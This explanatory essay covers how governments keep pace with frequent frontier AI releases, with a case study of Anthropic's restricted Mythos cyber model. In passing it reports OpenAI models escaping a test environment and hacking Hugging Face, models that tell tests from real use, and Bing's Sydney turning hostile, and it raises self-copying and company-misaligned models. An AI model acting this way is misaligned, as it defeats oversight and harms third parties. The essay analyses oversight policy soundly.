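# How governments and the public keep up with rapid frontier AI releases

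## How fast frontier models are released and who oversees them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic began selling in November 2026, writes software, builds financial analyses and helps physicists with calculations. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI make rival models in the United States, Mistral makes them in France, and several companies make them in China. These developers now release new models every few weeks, sometimes within days of one another. Most governments that want to oversee them act only as fast as they can pass laws. "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months," Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who had worked on AI policy in government, said in a report that The Indian Express carried in September 2026.

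### Releases and what comes before them

A release is the moment when a developer makes a model available outside the company. In one simple case, Google's AI technology chief announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*), and paying customers could use it the same day.

A model's release date is often harder to pin down because some releases are restricted, meaning that the developer gives the model only to selected organisations, usually for fear of misuse. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon, a larger model from the same family as Neon, to "a subset of cyber defenders", people who protect computer systems from attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who logs new models on his blog, noted that everyone else got it two weeks later. OpenAI began a similar staged release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI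 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first and ordinary subscribers were to follow within days, but access to its strongest hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. The next week OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model was available in its products and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

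Anthropic offers two kinds of access to the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Claude Mythos 5.2 must apply and pass a check.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. In November, the American company Thinking Machines released an open-weight model called Inkling 2 Mini, which is well below the frontier. Nobody can withdraw such a model once other people have copies on their own machines. Running one does not always require specialised hardware. Willison (2025) reported that an engineer had run Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on two desktop Macs.

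Developers use their models internally before releasing them, a stage called internal deployment. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for large software migrations before outsiders could buy access. Models can also cause harm before release. The Indian Express reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

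Outsiders learn what a model can do mainly from evaluations, which are structured tests of its abilities or behaviour. The widely quoted Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In pre-release testing, an outside body runs its tests before the model is released. Artificial Analysis did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, as it reported in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). It measured performance and price, whereas government testers look for dangerous abilities. Developers describe their own tests and safeguards in a system card. Anthropic published one with Fable 5.2 and directs readers to it from its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

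### The record from September to November 2026

Google had sped up its model releases by the end of the summer. In *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, Shao (2026) reports that the latest of these small, cheap models came three weeks after the one before.

The table lists the main releases of the three months that followed. Dates not given by the developer or the press come from the article list of Artificial Analysis (2026), which usually publishes on the day of a release or a few days later. For late November, those dates come from the recent headlines listed under an old post, Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025).

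| Date (2026) | Model and developer | Remarks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Overtook all of Google's models on the Intelligence Index | Shao |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Three weeks after 3.7 Flash | Shao |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Restricted at first | Axios |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 (xAI) | | Artificial Analysis |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Took first place on the index | Artificial Analysis |
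| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Cheaper than Astra | Artificial Analysis |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | Second place on the index | Artificial Analysis |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | Replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days | Artificial Analysis |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | First of the Gemini 4 models | Artificial Analysis |
| 6 October | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Strongest model from outside the US and China | Artificial Analysis |
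| Late October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Restricted; open to all about 10 November | Willison |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | One model, two kinds of access | Anthropic |
| Mid-November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | Cheapest of the Gemini 4 models | Willison |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Second place on the index | Artificial Analysis |
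| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Fourth Gemini 4 model | Kavukcuoglu |
| 20 November | Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | Open-weight | Artificial Analysis |

Releases come in clusters. Four developers released seven models between 21 and 30 September. Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks, counting from the release of Argon on 30 September. That is faster than the monthly releases the consultancy Aragon Research expected in the summer in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*.

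Some releases still run late. Google's chief executive had promised a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but the company had not released it by early September. Shao, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Google had discarded internal candidates because they improved too little on its smaller models.

### New models, refinements and version numbers

A list like this mixes new models with refinements of existing ones. A new model in the strict sense comes from a new pretraining run, the long and expensive computation in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. A refinement, which is quicker to make, changes an existing model through further training or better tools. Google's small models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can test changes at once, and the company says that loops of AI agents now help to refine them.

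A refinement to an existing model can matter as much as a new model, so overseers need to pay close attention to both. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, found that gains in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

The version number does little to distinguish the two, because the developer chooses it for commercial reasons. In *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"*, the engineer Osmani thought OpenAI had chosen "5.6" to manage expectations, since a "6.0" that behaved like the previous generation would have damaged trust in the company. Like everyone outside OpenAI, he was guessing. Earlier in the same series, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking two days after GPT-5.3 Instant, according to 9to5Mac.

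A model's name may not show how much its capabilities have changed, as two November releases illustrate. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as an upgrade of Fable 5.1, which could mean either a new training run or more work on an old one. In the company's own tests, its score on the Remote Labor Index, which gives models freelance projects to complete, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, and its score on a robotics simulation rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Other gains were smaller, including one of less than five points on a test of office work. Google gave Neon a name of its own, but it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, against 60 for Carbon. An agency that set its priorities by release names would have studied Neon closely and given Fable 5.2 little scrutiny.

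Google also left Argon, then seven weeks old, out of the comparison slide it published with Neon. A Google post reprinted in *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), by the tracking service Releasebot, omits Argon too, counting three new Gemini 4 models for text and code. Prices don't reliably show how the models rank either, since a temporary discount made Carbon cheaper than Neon until the end of November.

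The tests used to measure progress also change. Artificial Analysis revised its index in June and again by early September, and has since reached version 5.0.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 59 in July and Neon's score of 61 in November aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of tests. Comparing models on the same version gives a better idea of the pace. In September, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra six points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then about two months old.

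### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

In 2011 Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology tends to change faster than the law and the institutions that govern it. He saw two causes. Lawmakers write rules as if the current technology won't change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to revise those rules. The European Union's AI Act is an example of the first cause. The European Commission proposed it 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, and it passed in 2024. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, told a news conference in 2026 that those who adopted the act could not have imagined today's AI, The Indian Express reported.

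In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described a double bind that concerns evidence more than speed. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

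Collingridge's dilemma differs from the pacing problem, though some writers treat them as the same. A government that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know what a law on a new model should contain, because evidence about a model's effects builds up only as people use it. Bengio and colleagues call the present version of this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

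Collingridge's dilemma doesn't apply very well to a single model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can replace or withdraw it. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol within a week, and Anthropic has taken Claude Fable 5 offline and later restored it. The dilemma applies much better to open-weight models and to the general reliance on AI that grows up around whichever model is current. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that society can correct easily, in small steps, learning from each one. Frequent small releases could in principle work this way, but somebody has to learn from each release before the next one, and a week leaves little time for that.

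### Three levels of keeping up

"Keeping up" with releases can mean at least three things, and an overseer may manage one and fail at another.

The least demanding part of keeping up is knowing that a model exists. Anyone can find a general release online, though it may take some sorting. Releasebot had logged 492 updates to Gemini by early December, mixing new models with product features and promotional demonstrations. Outsiders learn of a restricted release or an internal deployment only if the developer chooses to disclose it or a law requires it to.

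Understanding what a model can do is harder. It takes skilled testers, computing power and time, and the results may describe a model that customers no longer use. A two-week study of GPT-6 Sol that began on the day of its release would have ended a week after the model was replaced. Testers may also lack direct access to the model. Anthropic routes many questions about biology or hacking from Fable to older models, so anyone who tests Fable through the public service is measuring several models and a filter. Mythos shows the underlying model's abilities more fully, but testers need separate permission to use it. The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

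Governments also need to be able to act in time. They might delay a release, order a fix, or warn hospitals and banks to repair their software before a model with new hacking skills becomes widely available. GPT-6 Astra shows how much this still depends on the developer. The company judged that the model might reach the "critical" level of OpenAI's safety framework, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then slowed the release to add safety tests. A government that understood Astra equally well would have needed legal authority or OpenAI's goodwill to get the same delay. Once the first copies of an open-weight model leave the developer's servers, governments can no longer prevent its release and can only prepare for its effects.

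### The overseers

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Its British counterpart is the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, requires them by law to disclose how they manage the gravest risks.

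Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models but cannot give developers orders. International expert panels gather evidence for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the panel that produces the International AI Safety Report. The US Congress could pass binding national rules, but by late September 2026 dozens of AI safety and security proposals had stalled there without a vote. The public has the least access to the models' inner workings and oversees developers indirectly, through the governments it elects and the products it chooses to use.

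## The argument that overseers must follow releases, and the objections

Following releases costs an overseer money, computing power and skilled staff, all of which could go to other work. The case for spending them rests on four premises:

1. Capabilities that matter for public safety can change from one release to the next.
2. Developers' own accounts of their models are not enough, because developers have an interest in the result.
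3. Learning about a capability late is costly, because some of the options for dealing with it close.
4. A release is a good point at which to look.

If all four hold, overseers need a standing ability to follow releases, with staff, tools and access in place by the day a model comes out. Most of the argument comes from two papers, one written before ChatGPT existed and one from 2026.

### Where the argument comes from

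In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone (University of Cambridge) and Jack Clark (Anthropic) proposed that governments track AI the way they track inflation or road traffic. They thought that facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments even though both had been in research and development for over a decade, and that the occasional expert meetings governments relied on were too slow. The paper defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes.

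Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The US standards agency NIST followed in 2019 with tests of more than a hundred systems. Both projects measured systems at a single point in time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous measurement, because companies keep updating their systems, and one that meets a standard may fail it a few months later. They also wanted governments to watch where companies were using large amounts of computing power, as an early sign of who would soon have a very capable model.

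They predicted that without such monitoring, new systems would catch policymakers off guard and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Five years later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns for federal rules, wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. That is close to the prediction, although it concerns executive action rather than legislation.

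Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that one day decide to restrain AI development will still be able to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He has in mind an international ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power, with AI chips gathered into monitored data centres. He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose that option and rates how reversible each one is. He considers the growing political influence of AI companies reversible, and the spread of chips to untracked locations difficult to reverse. He rates five developments as almost impossible to undo: more efficient training methods, new kinds of AI that need far less computing power, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of models that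 can run and copy themselves without human help.

Neither paper is mainly about releases. Whittlestone and Clark had in mind products already on the market and trends in research, and Barnett writes mostly about chips and training. Of the claims in the argument, the one that a release is a good time for overseers to look therefore has the least support in these papers.

### Large jumps and small steps

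Consecutive models can differ in ways that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Most releases change much less than that, so overseers might reasonably review only the large jumps, but they would need a rule for identifying them. California's legislature tried to write one in 2024 in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Supporters meant this threshold as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4.

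*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the rule would have missed an important change almost at once. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains to training in step-by-step reasoning and to extra computing time while it answered a question, rather than to the much larger training run that many people had expected. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

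Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no technical property that would work better as a threshold. Names and version numbers don't help either, as the large gains of Claude Fable 5.2 over Fable 5.1 showed. An overseer has to look at every release, at least briefly, to tell which ones are large. The objection is right about the burden, though. An agency could run a short set of tests on every release and spend weeks studying only the models that do unexpectedly well.

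Small steps can also add up. Suppose an agency studies a model closely only if it scores at least ten points above its predecessor on a test of hacking skills. If three releases in a row each gained six points, the agency would study none of them closely, although the third would score 18 points above the last model it had studied. The agency could solve this by comparing each release with the last model it studied closely. The second release would then be 12 points ahead and qualify for study.

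### What developers report about themselves

Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and no agency could repeat all the work of a large company's safety team. Developers also sometimes publish findings that hurt their own business, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to keep depending on developers' investigations for the foreseeable future, even if strict regulation passes and independent testing expands greatly.

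An agency can check a developer's safety testing without repeating it. A company's accountants know its books better than any auditor, but investors still want an audit because the company gains from a good result. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that over two years, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. ARI wants binding rules, so it has a reason to stress such cases. Still, a developer that can rewrite its commitments can also decide how much to report about them.

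Legislation could even make developers' accounts less reliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if discovering a dangerous property brought new legal duties, developers would have a reason to avoid investigating or disclosing it. The government would then learn less about the most worrying models than about others.

Whittlestone and Clark's proposal would give governments less access than such a check now requires. In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to company information and said governments should test what an ordinary customer could get. That was enough for a facial recognition system in 2021. A government that followed the footnote today could test Claude Fable 5.2 only through the public service's filter, and could not check the results that matter most for safety.

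Governments also have their own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, warns of biased enforcement and of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the agency meant to control it. Officials might also find fault with a company that has criticised them, or go easy on one that supplies their country's armed forces. These risks are a good reason to publish test methods and have more than one tester, but not to rely on the developer, whose interest in the result is larger and more direct.

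### Which options close

Barnett argues that a dangerous model is harder to control when a government learns of it late, largely because of the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which a government can find, but running the finished model takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that learns of a dangerous model before training begins can therefore stop it by controlling a small number of large data centres. Once the model exists, the government would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Barnett adds that ordering the developer to delete the model would not be enough, because training spreads copies over many machines and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival country that none survives.

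A government loses little when an option it would never use, such as joining an international halt, closes. Barnett also accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit a system that relies on liability or company reports. Two of the five developments he rates as almost impossible to reverse, more efficient training and new kinds of AI, come from research. An agency that followed releases would see their effects but could not undo them.

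Barnett also believes nobody can say in advance which capability would be too dangerous, or how many untracked chips would be too many. Governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it, so he advises them to act early. An agency that tests every release may also miss that point, so his reasoning supports early precautions, such as tracking chips, more strongly than it supports testing models. He still wants governments to track capabilities, through mandatory reports, outside audits and possibly permanent inspectors at developers' sites. Otherwise, he argues, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

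Options also close for more ordinary reasons, which make a better case for following releases. For example, hospitals run out of time to repair their software, and developers lose the chance to add safeguards to an open-weight model. People can accept these reasons without taking a view on whether governments should slow AI development.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that overseers need to move so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between the methods that make models more capable, the products that companies build with those models, and adoption, which requires people to change how they work. They think AI's risks and benefits arise mainly when people use it, so the speed at which methods improve is "not directly relevant" to AI's impact.

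Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slow. Electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up no more than 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

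The survey is out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week. But the argument about organisations doesn't depend on that figure, and it is persuasive for some overseers. A labour ministry that wants to know what AI is doing to jobs would learn more from regular surveys of employers than from a test of each new model.

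Misuse can cause harm before a model is widely adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), noting that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. A criminal can use a new model on the day it appears, and its developer can use it even earlier, as Anthropic's engineers did with Fable 5.2. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against hacking, biological weapons or harm arising inside the companies.

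Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree less with Whittlestone and Clark than their scepticism suggests. They oppose government control over what companies may release, and would rather spend on resilience, the ability of schools, hospitals and power grids to withstand attacks and recover from them. They argue that restrictions buy little time because open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. But they also want early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They describe voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. If defenders have only a few months before a capability becomes widely available, they need to know when that period starts.

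### Looking inside companies

Overseers who wait for a release may also look too late. A developer can use a powerful model for months before anyone else sees it, or never release it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one company that privately uses a model to make money on the financial markets, and another whose model helps build its successors or monitor the company's security but is at odds with the company's intentions. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of a testing environment. In Barnett's account, too, the trouble begins when a dangerous model exists, whether or not anyone releases it.

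Partly for these reasons, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan want what they call entity-based regulation, which applies to companies rather than to models. Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar, and Ball co-wrote their paper before he joined the White House science office. Their sample wording would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion in a year on developing general-purpose AI. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

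A company under such a law might have to report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and on the tests it used to find them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any big decision likely to increase capability greatly or add serious risk, whether it called that decision a new model, an update or a new internal use.

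This would avoid a problem with laws that require a report on every "new model," which have to define which refinements count as one. Companies must report trivial changes if the definition is too broad, and can leave out important ones if it is too narrow. A quarterly report from OpenAI at the end of November 2026 could have covered all six GPT-6 models it had released since September, together with anything it was using only internally.

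Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A bank's failure in one place can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Supervising an AI company would also cover dangers that no model test could find, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

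Companies might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Courts and banking regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, this would be easy to spot. The spread of dangerous capabilities is a harder problem. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, companies too small to be covered by the law would be selling those models or giving them away. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

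Officials would still have to follow models under entity-based regulation, because they would need to judge whether a company's tests were good enough and notice what its report left out. Releases help with this because they are public and let outsiders compare the company's account with their own results. The release of an open-weight model is also the last chance to stop it from spreading. But overseers need more than releases, including regular reports and notice of important internal uses.

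### General law

Legislatures could avoid having to keep up with releases by passing laws that don't mention particular technologies. Fraud is illegal whether the fraudster uses a forged letter or a chatbot. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses observed that not every technology generates litigation. She divided the common complaint that law lags behind technology into four problems. A new activity may need its own rule, or it may be unclear how existing law applies to it. An old rule may cover too much or too little, or it may have lost its purpose. A release that causes none of these problems requires no new law, however capable the model is.

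*Law Proofing the Future* goes further and argues that law must not try to keep up with technology at all, however fast the technology moves, because forecasts are too unreliable and early legislation has hidden drawbacks. According to the article, there are hundreds of proposals a year in the US federal government alone that target specific technological threats.

This is a good argument against rewriting statutes after every release. The wording of a good general law might last for decades, but the people who apply it still have to understand new models. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and other critical harms. A court applying such a duty has to decide what a careful developer would have done, which depends on what the model could do and which tests and safeguards were available at the time. Officials enforcing the duty would have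 to learn about new models every few weeks. Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, argues that regulators of new technologies need better technical tools and, above all, skilled people who understand those technologies and their problems.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

General law is usually enforced after somebody complains. Political scientists have long argued about whether oversight can work that way. In the early 1980s, many thought the US Congress was neglecting its duty to supervise federal agencies, because it held few systematic inspections. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that these critics were looking for only one kind of oversight.

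In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems in agencies by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, sending observers and holding hearings. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as centralised, active, direct and costly. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, and steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators were sensible to prefer alarms. A patrol can inspect only a sample of what agencies do and spends much of its time where nothing is wrong. With alarms, other people do most of the watching, and legislators hear about the problems their voters care about.

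Overseers of AI developers can follow releases themselves, or they can rely on complaints, lawsuits, incident reports and journalism to alert them to harm. Relying on these alerts is enough when somebody notices the harm, can trace it to the model and has a way to report it, and when it isn't too late for a remedy to help.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, known as Sydney, met these conditions. In long conversations it became erratic and sometimes hostile. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the developers evidently had not expected conversations of more than a handful of turns, and their testing missed the problem. Users and journalists published the conversations, everyone could see which product was responsible, and Microsoft limited the length of chats within two weeks. A government inspector would have added little, because the public had already tried things a tester might never have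 thought of, and Microsoft could change the service for everyone at once.

Suppose instead that a company releases an open-weight model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Most users never ask about viruses, so they have nothing to report. Anyone who asks and means to use the answer keeps quiet. The first public sign might be an outbreak many months later, and investigators might never connect it with the model. Even if they did, the company could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

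Waiting for an alarm would be useless here. Somebody has to test the model before release, with help from biologists who know what to ask, and has to be able to delay the release if the results are bad. Even that may fail, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest later checks, such as screening orders for synthetic biological material, so that a person with good instructions still can't get what they need. These checks would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

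Other harms are hidden but reversible. When a facial recognition system fails to identify someone, that person can't tell whether it would have done better with another face. Researchers had to run many faces through several systems to find the pattern reported in Gender Shades, and IBM then updated its product. Finding the pattern took a patrol, but the patrol could come after the release. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital is the opposite case, since everyone notices it immediately but the repair comes too late for some patients.

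Governments can arrange for some alarms to sound earlier by legally protecting whistleblowers, since employees see models that customers don't. Barnett favours such protection, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. The general public is less likely to help with hidden dangers, because most voters have little reason to study new models. Even a government that relied mainly on alarms would need some permanent expertise to respond to them. If an engineer reports that an unreleased model has escaped from its test environment, the official who takes the call has to judge how serious that is, which requires knowledge that can't be acquired quickly.

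Routine monitoring can also fail if officials can't use the results. Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government would pay for a "measurement body" that had poor links to the rest of the state and whose results didn't fit the decisions officials had to make. They advised starting with small projects, each for a specific department with a clear policy need. An agency that tests a model for hacking skills should know beforehand who would warn hospitals if the model could be used to attack them.

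## Claude Mythos: how one release reached governments in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic built a model that, by its own account, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company discussed it with US officials and at first gave it only to selected organisations. Governments rarely get that much notice, so this case is a fairly easy test of whether they can keep up with new releases.

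Press reports often confuse the models involved. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and never put it on general sale. On 9 June it launched a newer model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to selected organisations, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June launch, the two have the same trained parameters and differ only in their filters, though Tom's Hardware called Fable 5 a watered-down version of Mythos. The 5.2 versions that followed also differ only in their filters.

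### Six weeks before the announcement

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a new precaution. Early signs in training had worried the company, so it spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely, in case it damaged Anthropic's own systems. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help.

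Some outsiders also had access before April. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the model before its release. Anthropic also gave it to government organisations to test for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. In one outside test, it became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

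Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, says that many of its partner companies had already been using the model for several weeks. It also mentions "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's hacking abilities, but not when they began. The public may have had a hint before the announcement, since a blog post, VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026), mentions leaked materials that pointed to the model about two weeks earlier.

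Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and says in the system card that even its own safety policy did not require this. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a commentary from later in April, objected that a government had to rely on a company's goodwill. It added that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely, though the events of June cast doubt on that claim.

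### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

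In the first two months the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now confirming each flaw, reporting it to the software's maintainers, and getting a repair written and installed.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of them provide power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new organisations. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of 14 countries friendly to the United States, including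 Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan.

A private company, in close contact with the US government, was deciding which countries' utilities got a head start. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in mid-May that governments around the world were clamouring for access to Mythos Preview and a similar OpenAI model. German banks were consulting the authorities about the risks, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

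Just Security mentions reports in April that unauthorised users had gained access to the model despite the restriction. The restriction also left out most defenders. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need tools like this.

### The dispute over the size of the advance

People disagreed all spring about how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk that required urgent action. The British government's AI Security Institute tested it and called it a step up from previous models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who found it suspicious that Anthropic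 would advertise a powerful model but not let outsiders evaluate it.

By 20 May the trade press was publishing stories such as Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But one person in that story said the model needed less detailed instructions than its predecessors, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. Wiblin, a podcast host who had presented an alarmed video about the model in April, answered "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

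Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026, reviews the public evidence on two skills that people had been lumping together: finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index, and models' scores on it had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored at a level the trend would have reached about seven months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

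It was much less clear that the model was better at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited free software, had reportedly already run several AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, a minor one. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

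Some of the disagreement came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Several tests had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, but Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. Many of the first tests were also too easy to show the difference between the April version and GPT-5.5, since both scored close to the maximum, and harder tests appeared only later.

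### Fable 5 and the export controls

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, writing in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards were now robust enough. Anyone outside the company who had planned around the first statement would have expected more time before a general release.

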